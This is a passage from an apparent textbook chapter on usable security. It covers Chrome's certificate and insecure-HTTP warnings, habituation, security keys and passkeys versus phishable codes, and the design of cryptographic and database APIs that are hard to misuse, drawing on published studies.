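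Clock errors were harder to fix without involving the user. A device whose clock is three months behind will reject a certificate issued last week, because the certificate does not seem valid yet. Chrome began to show a separate page telling users to correct their clocks. Users changed the clock before leaving this page in 53% of cases, compared with 3.9% when Chrome showed the general warning for a clock error.

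Acer and colleagues conclude that specific instructions help more than a general security warning. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Chrome showed the new clock page only when it could detect that the clock was wrong, which at first meant at least a year slow or more than two days fast, and people are more likely to notice large errors. The team also left out a link for continuing to the site, because an attacker might try to trigger the clock page in place of the more frightening general warning.

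Some causes were outside Google's control. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose faults produced the most reports. Faults on government sites are especially harmful because they teach people to ignore warnings where they pay their taxes. The team contacted three governments, and the US government fixed several dozen sites.

Acer's team expected their changes to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings. In the invented example, removing a quarter of the false alarms would leave about 7,500 for each attack, so Chrome still needed a better warning.

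### More obedience, little more understanding

Google had already redesigned that warning in 2014. Chrome users were heeding only about a third of certificate warnings, although Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, had found that Firefox users heeded about two-thirds of theirs. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign, which was meant to help people understand the warning or, if that failed, to at least get more of them to turn back.

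The old text said that the server had presented a certificate from an entity the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text began "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. This lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

The team tested understanding with short surveys, using the old and new Chrome texts and those of three other browsers. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. Of the two choices, the correct one was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% with the old text. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

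The new text did not improve people's understanding of what was at risk. Ignoring a warning on facebook.com exposes the user's data on Facebook, but 75% of those who read the new text thought it would also expose things like bank statements and documents on their computer. People showed some judgement about false alarms, rating an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, but they did this equally well whichever text they read.

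To measure adherence, the share of warnings that people heed, the team randomly assigned some users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings:

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, while the new design nearly doubled adherence. After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

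The old design presented leaving and continuing as equally good choices. The new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing until the user clicked "Advanced", an approach Felt and colleagues call opinionated design. They introduced both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Earlier research they cite found that extra steps such as hidden links raised adherence by 2–15%, which suggests that the blue button and the rest of the layout also mattered.

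### Steering people who don't understand

One objection to the redesign is that Google steered people without informing them. The researchers shared this concern and wrote that they wanted to convince users, not confuse or trick them. They acknowledged that some people might miss the "Advanced" link and think they couldn't continue, or might switch browsers. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants had asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past.

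Felt's team watched Chrome's help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link. This is weak evidence that people could find it, because someone who thinks a site is broken, as two people did in Egelman's study, has no reason to complain about a hidden link.

A better reply is that the old design also steered people. Two equal buttons suggest that both choices are reasonable, and users made half of their decisions about Chrome's certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, so few users can have weighed the evidence. The possible losses are also unequal, because turning back from a harmless site is usually an inconvenience, while ignoring a real attack could send a dissident to prison. People can also benefit from a warning they misunderstand. In Egelman's study, about a third of those who left the phishing site thought leaving would cancel a real order, but they still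 protected their passwords.

How strongly a warning should steer people depends on how often it is right. In the invented example, raising adherence from 30.9% to 58.3% would stop 27 more attacks and turn people away from about 274,000 more harmless sites. That is hard to defend if the sites matter to people and the attacks are mild. Strong steering is much easier to justify for a phishing warning that appears only on confirmed phishing sites, because nearly everyone who turns back benefits.

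### Habituation

People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, an effect researchers call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), using brain scans and a three-week field experiment on permission warnings. Adherence fell substantially over the three weeks, but much more slowly for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. According to a BYU Marriott School of Business press release, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), such changes led people to notice and follow warnings "20 percent more of the time".

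Attention can fade quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a related brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

Adherence to Chrome's redesigned certificate warning held steady for months instead of showing the same decline, probably because most users saw no more than one warning a month. Showing a warning rarely is therefore a better remedy than changing its appearance, because a new appearance draws attention back to false alarms as well as real ones. Changing the appearance may still help where frequent prompts are unavoidable, as they may be for AI agents that ask permission before they act.

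Habituation also spreads between messages that look alike. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. Felt's team followed this principle by reserving red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which are false alarms less often than certificate warnings.

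### From padlocks to permission

For many years, browsers relied mainly on passive indicators to show whether a connection was secure. The padlock was meant to reassure people on encrypted pages, so they had to protect themselves by noticing when it was missing, which people are bad at. SiteKey, a sign-in system used by Bank of America, showed customers a picture they had chosen so they would recognize the real site. In a test that Egelman and colleagues describe, 92% of participants signed in even when the picture was missing.

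Extended validation certificates, which cost more and verify a company's legal identity, had the same weakness. Internet Explorer 7 marked them by turning the address bar green and displaying the company's name. A 2007 study found that this made people no less likely to fall for phishing. Participants who had read a help file about it were less suspicious of fraudulent sites that showed no warning.

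The padlock also became less informative as HTTPS spread. By about 2020, browsers loaded 95–99% of pages over HTTPS, including many fraudulent ones, so the padlock couldn't help people tell which pages were legitimate.

Chrome's "Not secure" label marks the exception instead, but it is still passive. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses. People may overlook the label. It can't appear when an unencrypted page immediately redirects to an encrypted one, although an attacker can hijack the connection in that moment. And it appears only after the browser has connected, when the damage may already be done.

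Chrome now asks users for permission before it connects to a public site without HTTPS. Google had offered this as an optional setting since 2022. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that it would become the default with Chrome 154 in October 2026. On 21 October 2026, Google said that it had turned on the warnings for all users.

Google could make the change only because so few pages were still unencrypted. In 2015, when that was true of more than half, such a warning would have interrupted people constantly. Even in 2025, warning on every unencrypted page would have been disruptive, so Google made three exceptions or preparations:

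- Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for a site unless the user has stayed away from it for at least two weeks.
- It doesn't warn about private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use. No certificate authority can certify these, because many devices share the same address, and an attacker would have to be on the local network to exploit the connection.
- Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic. Many used HTTP only to redirect people to a secure page, and simply hadn't got round to changing it.

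In a trial before the launch, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and the 95th-percentile user saw fewer than three. Early results after the launch show even fewer warnings. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), Google reports that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Phone users see warnings less often than desktop users.

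These figures show that Google has limited the interruptions, which should slow habituation, but they don't show how many people turn back or how many attacks the warning prevents. The warning presumably appears mostly on harmless sites, so it shares the certificate warning's base-rate problem. But its message is more accurate, because it says only that the site doesn't support a secure connection, which is true whether or not anyone is attacking. The design is also milder. In the version Google showed in 2025, the buttons for continuing and returning were both in plain view.

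### A checklist for adding a warning

1. Try to fix the problem without asking.
2. Collect real cases and find out what triggers them. Fix the most common harmless causes first.
3. If the user can correct the cause, tell her how, as Chrome does with clocks.
4. Estimate how many harmless actions the warning will interrupt for each harm it prevents. If the cost is too high, make the detection more accurate before launching.
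5. Run a small trial and count how often people see the warning. Check the most affected users as well as the typical one.
6. Interrupt before the harm can happen, and make the warning look different from less serious messages.
7. Say what might happen and what to do, in a few plain words. Test whether people understand, and compare their scores with guessing.
8. Make the safe choice the easiest one, and make sure that closing the window is safe. Push harder only where the warning is usually right, and let people who have a good reason to continue find out how.
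9. Test the wording and the design separately, so that you know which one works.
10. After launch, keep measuring how often the warning appears and how many people heed it. If adherence falls, look for new false alarms before making the warning more forceful.

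## Replace the secret that can be stolen: security keys and passkeys

A browser can warn a customer about a phishing site only after someone has identified the site. Until then, she has to notice that the address isn't quite her bank's. If she doesn't, two-factor authentication protects her only if the thief can't steal the second proof along with the password. He can often steal a six-digit code. A security key is a small device that signs a login challenge only for the right website, so a thief running a fake site gets nothing he can use from it.

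### Why a thief can phish a code

When a customer types her password into a fake bank page, the thief's software can immediately enter it on the bank's real site. The bank then texts her a code, which she also types into the fake page. The bank can't tell that the code reached it through a thief, because the code is the same whichever page she types it into.

Making codes expire quickly doesn't help much, since software can pass on a stolen code in seconds. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) reports that codes from an authenticator app change every 30 to 60 seconds, while texted codes may work for hours or even days. It also cites an experiment in which researchers persuaded half of the participants to hand over a texted code. With a better warning in the text message, only 8% did. But even a good warning depends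 on the reader noticing that something is wrong, and a customer who thinks she is signing in to her bank expects to be asked for a code.

Password managers offer some protection. ImperialViolet's *Security Keys* (2018) points out that they don't fill in a password on the wrong site, and that people can use them without waiting for websites to change anything. But the password is still a secret that its owner can copy. If the manager leaves the box empty on a fake page, she may assume it has malfunctioned and paste the password in herself.

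### How a security key signs in

Lang, Czeskis and colleagues (2016), in *Security Keys*, describe the design that Google helped develop. When Alice registers a key with her bank:

1. The bank's site sends her browser a challenge, which is a random value.
2. The browser passes a fingerprint of the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site that sent it.
3. Alice touches the key. It generates a new key pair for that address and returns the public key and a "key handle", a label for finding the private key again.
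4. The bank stores the public key and the handle with her account.

When she signs in later:

1. She enters her password, and the bank sends a new challenge with the handle.
2. The browser again adds the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The security key checks that the handle belongs to that address. If it doesn't, the key rejects the request.
4. Alice touches the key, which signs the challenge with her private key.
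5. The bank checks the signature with the public key it stored.

Now suppose Alice is at bamk.com, a copy of her bank's page. The thief can forward the bank's real challenge and handle to her, but her browser reports the address as bamk.com. The handle belongs to a different address, so the key won't sign. Schneier on Security's *On Security Tokens* quotes Google's Mark Risher as saying that "the *site* has to prove itself to the key." Even if Alice is fooled and the thief has her password, she has no code to give him.

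An attacker with a forged certificate for the bank's real address is harder to stop, because the browser would report the correct address. To detect this attack, the key can also sign an identifier of the encrypted connection. If the attacker is relaying messages between two connections, the identifiers won't match, and the bank can end the session.

The design also gives users nothing new to manage. In Google's version, the handle is the private key, encrypted so that only the same device can read it. The website stores the handle, so the device never runs out of space. Because each account has its own key pair, two sites can't compare their records to learn that they share a customer.

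Malicious software on Alice's computer remains a threat. It can misuse an account while she is signed in. It can also change a payment before she approves it, because the key has no screen to show her the details. However, it can't copy the private key, and each signature requires her touch.

### Keys for 50,000 employees

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, who had used one-time codes, mostly from a similar-looking USB device. Lang and colleagues found that, over a sample period, sign-in failed 3% of the time with codes and never with security keys, and that employees signed in faster with the keys. Consumers who chose security keys also saved time. CyberScoop reported that signing in took them nearly two-thirds less time than with texted codes, and Yubico's *Google publishes two-year study on use of FIDO U2F Security Keys* relays a Google claim that it was four times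 faster than with Google's authenticator app. Yubico makes the keys, so both companies behind that last figure have an interest in it.

Support requests rose slightly while Google was handing out the keys, then fell. In every period with data, codes caused more requests per employee than security keys did. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Google bought about two keys per employee, one for each computer, and judged that the savings justified the extra cost.

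These results come from the company that designed the keys, whose employees had to use them. Most got a tiny key that stayed in the USB port, so unlike ordinary users, they never had to look for it. Doerfler's team found that Google account holders with two-factor authentication passed only 67% of security key challenges, compared with 82% for texted codes. Nearly everyone who tried to use the key succeeded, so people mostly failed because they didn't have it with them.

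### What each challenge stopped

Doerfler's team, most of whom worked at Google, measured how well each type of challenge that Google issues when a sign-in looks suspicious keeps hijackers out. They studied challenges that Google had issued in early 2018, including 300,000 to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers who had the right password, and 453 to people attacking 214 specific accounts. They counted an attack as stopped if the attacker did not pass the challenge.

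| Challenge | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Code sent to a backup email account | 100% | 92% | – |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Name the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |
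| Name the place of the last sign-in | 100% | 10% | – |

Even a weak question stops most bots, which have a stolen password but little else. Phishers get past questions much more often because they can ask their victims for the answers. Prompts probably work better than texted codes because they show the type and location of the device trying to sign in, so the owner may spot the thief.

The perfect score for security keys is the least reliable number in the table. Its margin of error for phishing is 28 percentage points, which implies only about a dozen attempts. It would be unsurprising for all twelve to fail even if phishers could get past the key one time in five. The data are consistent with security keys stopping phishing, but the case for them has to rest on their design, which gives a fake site nothing to relay.

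The scores for codes are probably too high as well. In 38% of the phishing attempts where Google asked for a texted code, the phisher skipped the challenge to look for an easier one. Many phishers in 2018 evidently didn't bother to relay codes, and they would have more reason to if every account used them. Google also gave each account the strongest challenge its owner was likely to pass, so the rows describe different groups of accounts.

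### A strong factor for a few, or a weaker one for everyone?

Suppose that 10% of Google accounts had used security keys, that the keys stopped every phishing attack, and that attackers chose accounts at random. The 10% is generous, since fewer than 10% of accounts had two-factor authentication of any kind. Measured by coverage times correct use times stopping power, the keys would have stopped 10% of bulk phishing. Texted codes on every account would have stopped 96%. Asking everyone for the phone number on the account would have stopped 26%, even though phishers usually answered correctly.

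Dissidents and others who expect a determined attacker should get a security key, whatever the best policy is for a billion accounts. A texted code stopped 76% of targeted attempts, but determined attackers try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have a 56% chance of getting in. Some successful attacks in the data involved as many as nine challenges. Doerfler and colleagues likewise recommend risk-based challenges for everybody and security keys for those who choose them.

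Challenging everyone at every sign-in would be too much trouble for users. *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019) describes a Google experiment in which 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when challenged. Of the people challenged for signing in from an unfamiliar device and network, only 48% got in during the same session, although 97% did so within a week. Some of the failures may have been hijackers. Limiting challenges to suspicious sign-ins spares most people this trouble. In *Verify It's You*, a study of 65 people by Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, participants considered that approach more usable than equivalent two-factor authentication and more secure than a password alone.

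### People who could use the key but didn't want it

The results from Google's employees can't show whether people would choose to use a security key themselves. In *A Qualitative Study on Usability and Acceptability of Yubico Security Key*, Das, Russo and colleagues (2017) asked students on a security course to set one up with their own Gmail accounts while describing what they were doing.

About a third of the first group failed. The main obstacle was a link on Yubico's website labelled "Try out this key", which led to a demonstration that wasn't connected to any account. Students completed it and thought they had finished, or repeated it for up to ten minutes. Others inserted the key upside down or searched the browser's settings instead of Google's. Many mistook the button for a fingerprint reader, which is dangerous because they might think nobody else could use a lost key.

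Students also had trouble checking whether the key worked. The natural test is to sign out and back in, but Google had marked the computer as trusted by default, so they could sign in without the key.

Yubico then made the demonstration less prominent, helped people identify their model, and linked to each service's own instructions. A year later, the researchers repeated the test with 35 students from the same course, and all of them registered their keys. The paper gives the size of the first group as 21 in one place and 27 in another, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the improvement is large with either count.

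But making the key easier to set up did not reliably make people want it. Nobody in the first group kept using it, and several left theirs in a box of spare hardware. In the second group, five of the ten people who answered a follow-up survey said they still used it, but the university had meanwhile made two-factor authentication compulsory for student accounts. Das, Dingman and Camp (2018), in *Why Johnny Doesn't Use Two Factor*, say the main remaining reasons for refusal were fear of losing the device and the belief that nobody would attack one's own account. Some students, including one who asked "Why is it still asking for a password?", also saw no benefit in adding a step without removing the old one.

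Other studies suggest that the service matters as much as the device. Joshua Reynolds and colleagues asked people to set up a YubiKey, a type of security key, on three services. *Yubikey Usability Study*, a summary by Seamons, one of the researchers, reports that most participants set it up easily with Google, which guided them through the steps, but fewer than half succeeded with Facebook or Windows 10. *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods*, by Reese, Smith and colleagues, reports more positive results. Its 30 participants generally found all five methods easy to set up, though a few had difficulty with the hardware token.

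Even people who have set up a security key may rarely use it. Ciolino, Parkin and Dunphy's *Of Two Minds about Two-Factor* found that only 28% of visits to accounts with a key involved pressing it, presumably because people were already signed in or using a trusted computer. This is convenient, but it gives them little practice for when they need the key. The study's participants also tended to have a better experience with texted codes than with keys.

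### Why passwords lasted

In 2012 Joseph Bonneau, Cormac Herley and two colleagues published a framework for comparing sign-in methods. It lists 25 benefits that a method might offer, covering usability, security and "deployability", which includes things like cost and whether existing websites and browsers can support the method. Lang's team used it to compare security keys with passwords:

| Benefits | Passwords | Security keys |
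|---|---|---|
| Usability (8) | 4 fully, 1 partly | 3 fully, 2 partly |
| Deployability (6) | 6 fully | 3 fully, 2 partly |
| Security (11) | 4 fully, 1 partly | 11 fully |

The people who built security keys also did the scoring, and they rated codes lower on phishing resistance than the 2012 paper had. They had good reason to, because attackers had recently phished accounts that used codes. Passwords still scored better than security keys in three ways. A website can accept a password from anyone with any browser, the user doesn't have to buy or carry anything, and she can reset her password if she forgets it.

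A count of benefits can't settle which method is better, because it gives every benefit the same weight. Someone who would lose ten years of email if she lost her key could sensibly care more about recovery than about several of the security benefits. She can also use a security key only on websites that support it. According to *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?*, passwords have survived because earlier replacements improved security but could not match them on both usability and deployability.

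### From a second factor to a passkey

Google's original design became an open standard, Universal 2nd Factor (U2F), through the FIDO Alliance, an industry group with more than 250 member companies. U2F added a step after the password.

Its successor, FIDO2, can replace the password. The FIDO Alliance developed it with the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. One part, WebAuthn, defines how a website asks a browser to create or use a credential, and another defines how the browser communicates with a separate device. The challenge, the signature and the check on the site's address work much as before, but the device can also require a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before it signs. Sign-in then still requires two things, the device and the means to unlock it, but the user sends the website neither a password nor a fingerprint.

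With FIDO2, the device can also be one that people already own. *Platform vs Roaming Authentication on Smartphones* (Wuersching, Putz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between separate authenticators, such as a YubiKey, and those built into a phone or computer. A built-in authenticator costs nothing extra, but if its private keys can't leave the phone, a user who loses the phone loses all of them at once.

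Passkeys address this by allowing copies. A passkey is a FIDO2 credential on a phone or computer, and password managers from Apple, Google and others can sync it to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. Signing in to that account on a new phone restores the owner's passkeys. Passkeys therefore deal with two of the students' complaints, since users don't depend on a single device or have to type a password first.

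Recovery matters this much because the alternatives usually fail. In Doerfler's data, people trying to recover a Google account passed only 22% of challenges that sent a code to a backup email account, 22% of security questions, and 7% of requests for a printed backup code.

In exchange, the user has to trust the cloud account. The private key in a hardware security key never leaves the device, but a synced passkey is only as safe as the process for adding a new device to the account. The large vendors encrypt the copies and ask for another secret, such as the passcode of an existing device, before releasing them. An attacker who tricks the owner into giving up that secret as well may get every passkey at once.

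NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* take a position between the two. They accept synced passkeys at the second of three levels of assurance if access to the synced copies requires more than one factor. The highest level requires a private key that nobody can export, which rules out synced passkeys. This division seems sensible. Most people are far more likely to type a password into a fake page or lose a phone than to face an attacker who breaks into their cloud account and also obtains the passcode. An administrator who controls a company's systems has more reason to worry about such an attacker, and her employer can give her two hardware keys.

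It is harder to say how far people have moved away from passwords. Yubico's *Password Party's Over* (2025) reports a survey in which 48% of Americans said they used the same password for several accounts, and only 3% thought a hardware security key was the most secure way to sign in. Yubico benefits from finding that people need educating about its products, and the 3% measures opinion rather than use. Vendors' totals of accounts with a passkey also need caution, because people can create a passkey and keep signing in with a password. The share of sign-ins that use a passkey would be more informative.

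### Ways around a passkey

Most of the remaining problems involve the fallback for when a passkey isn't available. If a website also accepts a password and a texted code, a thief's fake page can claim that passkeys are temporarily out of order and ask for the password and code instead. The passkey won't sign for the fake site, but the thief can log in without it. A customer who believes the message is no better protected than she was before she created the passkey.

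A site can refuse to fall back to a weaker login method. Google's risk-based challenges do this to some extent, since someone who fails a strong challenge cannot choose a weaker kind. But an account's owner who doesn't have her phone may then have to wait until she can get back to a familiar device or network. That is tolerable for a day, but not if she has lost her only phone for good. *You still use the password after all* (2020), a study of FIDO2 keys in a small company, also found that people feared being locked out, so a strict policy may discourage them from signing up.

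Syncing helps less when people change vendors. Someone who moves from an iPhone to an Android phone may have her passkeys in an Apple account that the new phone can't read. She can avoid this by storing them in a password manager that works on both phones, or by creating a new passkey at each site before she gives up the old phone, but few people will think of this in time. The FIDO Alliance has been developing a common format for transferring passkeys, which should help if vendors support it well.

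Shared devices cause a different problem. A family tablet has one passcode, and anyone who knows it may be able to use every passkey on the tablet. A password can be kept from others in the house. For someone living with an abusive partner who knows her passcode, a passkey on a shared device could be a worse choice than a password, even though it protects her much better against a stranger on the internet.

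An intruder who gets into an account once can also add his own passkey. If the owner notices and changes her password, as users have long been advised to do, his passkey may still work. To remove it, she has to find the list of passkeys in her account settings and recognize which one isn't hers.

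## Design programming interfaces that are hard to misuse

A browser checks a site's certificate whether or not the site's owner wants it to. A phone app needs the same check when it connects to its company's server, but the programmer can switch the check off, and users can't tell. Programmers control such protections through programming interfaces (APIs), the commands that let one piece of software use another.

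### Why app developers switched off the check

*Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013) followed up the team's 2012 study of 13,500 popular free Android apps. In 1,074 of them, about 8%, the team had found code that accepted any certificate, or a certificate for any address. Someone running the Wi-Fi in a café could present their own certificate to such an app and read what it sent. Apple reviews iPhone apps before they go on sale, but when the team attacked 697 iPhone apps that made encrypted connections, 98 (14%) leaked sensitive information.

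Both platforms checked certificates by default, so the team contacted 78 developers of vulnerable apps to ask why their apps didn't. Fourteen agreed to an interview. Five had switched off the check during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates, which no authority vouches for, and then released the app without switching it back on. One developer accepted all certificates because some users had self-signed ones and Android had no ready-made warning to show those users. Another had trusted a popular networking library that left the check off by default.

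Some developers had the technical skill to investigate but misunderstood the threat. One inspected his app's traffic, saw that it was encrypted, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the app would also have sent encrypted traffic to an attacker.

Telling developers about the flaw did not reliably get it fixed. Three months later, 21 of the 78 had fixed it, 51 had not, and six apps were no longer available. Nine of the 14 interviewed developers fixed their apps, compared with 12 of the other 64. Personal help probably explains part of the difference, but developers who agree to an interview are also likely to care more.

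### Developers are not the enemy

Adams and Sasse had defended employees against the charge of carelessness, and Matthew Green and Matthew Smith did the same for programmers. Green and Smith, in *Developers Are Users Too*, a 2015 talk, asked whether designers of cryptographic libraries should adopt methods from human-computer interaction. Their 2016 article, *Developers Are Not the Enemy!*, rejects the assumption that programmers are experts who should know better. *Usable Crypto APIs*, an entry in a university's collection of design guidelines, lists the article's ten recommendations. The main ones are:

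- Build cryptography into ordinary interfaces, so that most programmers never have to deal with it directly.
- Make defaults safe and unambiguous.
- Make the interface hard to misuse, and make mistakes cause visible errors.
- Let people learn and use it without expertise in cryptography, and ideally without documentation.
- Make it powerful enough to meet programmers' other requirements as well as the security ones.
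- Provide a testing mode with reduced security.
- Help with what the end user sees when something goes wrong.

Fahl's interviews support several items on this list. A testing mode would have helped the five developers with test servers, and a standard warning would have helped the one who had no warning to show. This support isn't independent, since Smith worked on both the interviews and the list. Some items can also conflict, because an interface with few options is easier to learn but may not do everything a programmer needs.

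### Three choices or none

Suppose an app has to encrypt two messages. With a traditional library, the programmer might write:

```
nonce   = "0000000000000000"
secret1 = encrypt(message1, key, cipher="AES", mode="CTR", nonce)
secret2 = encrypt(message2, key, cipher="AES", mode="CTR", nonce)
```

The cipher is the basic scrambling method, the mode determines how to apply it to a long message, and the nonce is a value that should never repeat under the same key. AES and CTR are sound choices, but the repeated nonce ruins them. In this mode, the cipher turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, S. It combines S with the message by an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which flips each message bit where S has a 1. Both messages get the same S, and XORing anything with S twice cancels it out:

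**secret1 ⊕ secret2 = (message1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (message2 ⊕ S) = message1 ⊕ message2**

An eavesdropper who can guess one message can therefore read the other without the key. The program runs normally and its output looks scrambled, so an ordinary test won't reveal the mistake.

A safer interface leaves out the choices:

```
secret1 = encrypt(message1, key)
secret2 = encrypt(message2, key)
```

The library picks the cipher and mode, generates a new nonce for each message, and stores the nonce with the encrypted text. The programmer still has to keep the key safe.

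### Five libraries compared

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) tested whether simpler interfaces produce safer code. The researchers emailed more than 52,000 Python programmers, and 256 completed the study using the library they had been assigned. Each wrote code for an imaginary app that recorded problems such as pollution and child labour in places where someone might seize the user's phone. The researchers graded whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

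Three of the five libraries were promoted as easy to use. The table covers the simpler tasks, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts. It compares each library's odds of success (successes divided by failures) with those for PyCrypto, the most popular library.

| Library | Claims ease of use | Odds that code worked | Odds that working code was secure | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
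| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 | 19.3 | 67.2 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 | 11.3 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 24.5 | 40.8 |

Developers wrote much more secure code with the three simple libraries. M2Crypto's security advantage over PyCrypto could be due to chance, and so could the small leads cryptography.io and PyNaCl had in working code.

Keyczar had the simplest kind of interface but poor documentation, an 11-page technical report with a few short examples. Across both kinds of task, 18 of its 23 working solutions were secure, the best rate of any library. But its 37 users were given 91 tasks in total, so only 20% of the tasks ended in secure code. People assigned to Keyczar were also much more likely to drop out than those assigned to PyCrypto. Outside an experiment, they might have switched to a library that was easier to get working but more dangerous.

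Acar's team concluded that documentation and examples mattered perhaps even more than a simple interface. The evidence supports this for getting code to work, since PyCrypto's users managed well despite its complexity, and pasting in code roughly tripled the odds of a working solution whichever library people used. But good documentation did not make up for the security problems of a complicated interface. Examples could also make code less secure. Of the eleven PyCrypto users who chose DES, an obsolete cipher, nine cited blog posts or forum answers that contained insecure code.

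The best evidence that simpler interfaces lead to more secure code comes from comparing two layers of the cryptography.io library. The simple layer, "recipes", was enough for most single-key tasks, while tasks with public and private keys mostly required the complex layer, "hazmat". Working code written with cryptography.io was less often secure on the public-key tasks than on the single-key ones. With the other four libraries, it was more often secure on the public-key tasks, so task difficulty doesn't explain the drop and the complex layer probably does.

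Simple interfaces were not enough when they lacked features that programmers needed. PyNaCl and Keyczar had no built-in way to store a key in encrypted form, so programmers had to devise their own, often badly. They did worst at certificate checking, where only 22.4% of those asked to write a check produced one that worked, and none of those was secure, though three of the five libraries gave little or no direct help with the task.

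Of 396 working solutions, 78 were insecure even though the programmer believed they were secure. The programmers were volunteers who knew they were protecting people in danger, so programmers with a deadline and no such reason to be careful might do worse.

### Programmers who weren't thinking about security

Acar's participants knew they were supposed to encrypt something. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) studied a task where the need for security is less obvious. They watched 20 computer science students write code to store users' passwords. A careful programmer adds a random value, called a salt, to each password and stores a hash of the result, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. The salt gives two people with the same password different hashes, so a thief who steals the database can't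 crack both at once.

Across this study and another in 2018, no student stored passwords securely unless the researchers asked for security. Many said they would have done so for a real company. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), the researchers tested this claim by hiring freelancers online for a similar job. Working for a client evidently didn't solve the problem. According to Sophos News (2019), only 15 of the 43 freelancers used a salt, and 16 submissions contained code obviously copied from the internet.

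*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) adds that freelancers held a wider range of misconceptions than students, and that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. Asking for security can help, but a client who wants a registration page may not know to ask. Cryptographic frameworks generally make secure password storage optional, so it protects users only if the programmer thinks to turn it on.

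### Make the unsafe program impossible

Even a framework with safe defaults may leave the unsafe commands available. A stricter approach is to reject code that uses them, either when it is compiled (turned into a runnable program) or in a check before release.

Injection flaws are a good example. Suppose a site looks up customers by inserting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name might make the database reveal or delete other people's records. Programmers can prevent this by checking every input, but they have to remember every time. A framework can instead treat trusted commands and ordinary text as different types of data, and let only commands reach the database:

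```
query("find customer where name = " + typed_name)    # rejected
query("find customer where name = ?", typed_name)    # accepted
```

The first line mixes the visitor's text into the command, so the program won't compile. In the second line, the programmer writes the command with a blank, and the framework fills in the name so that the database can't treat it as an instruction.

Acar and colleagues cite a comparison by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt of two web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks. Automatic protections improved security overall, while programmers readily forgot or neglected the ones they had to apply themselves. Two applications are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the password studies.

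Fahl's team designed a remedy of this kind for Android. The operating system would check the certificate on every encrypted connection, and no app could replace that check with its own code. A developer with a test server could switch off the check for one app through a setting outside the app. The setting would affect only her own phone, so her customers would still be safe if she forgot to switch the check back on. She could also use a configuration file to list the certificates the app should trust, which would let her use a self-signed one safely. If a check failed, Android could refuse the connection or show a standard warning.

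The team compared this design with the 13,500 apps and reported that it covered every use they found. This is their own assessment, but they had good reason to look for unmet needs, because programmers who couldn't do something they required would be tempted to break the new protection as they had broken the old one. Some companies, for instance, inspect employees' encrypted traffic, which conflicts with an app that trusts only certain certificates, so the design let company administrators turn off that restriction.

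### What the stricter approach costs

Changing the platform could protect users whose app developers never respond to a warning, but only whoever controls the platform can change it. A company needs a central team with similar authority over its own code. Without one, a group with a deadline can keep using the old commands. The team also needs enough staff to help with difficult cases, or everyone will have a reason to evade its rule.

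Old code is the other main difficulty. Fahl's team avoided much of it by changing parts of Android behind the commands that apps already used. The injection rule is harder to introduce because it rejects existing programs. If a company had 5,000 database commands to rewrite and each took ten minutes, the work would take about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. These figures are invented, and testing could easily take longer than rewriting. It would be easier to apply the rule to new code first and keep a list of old exceptions to remove, but the exceptions would stay vulnerable until they were rewritten.

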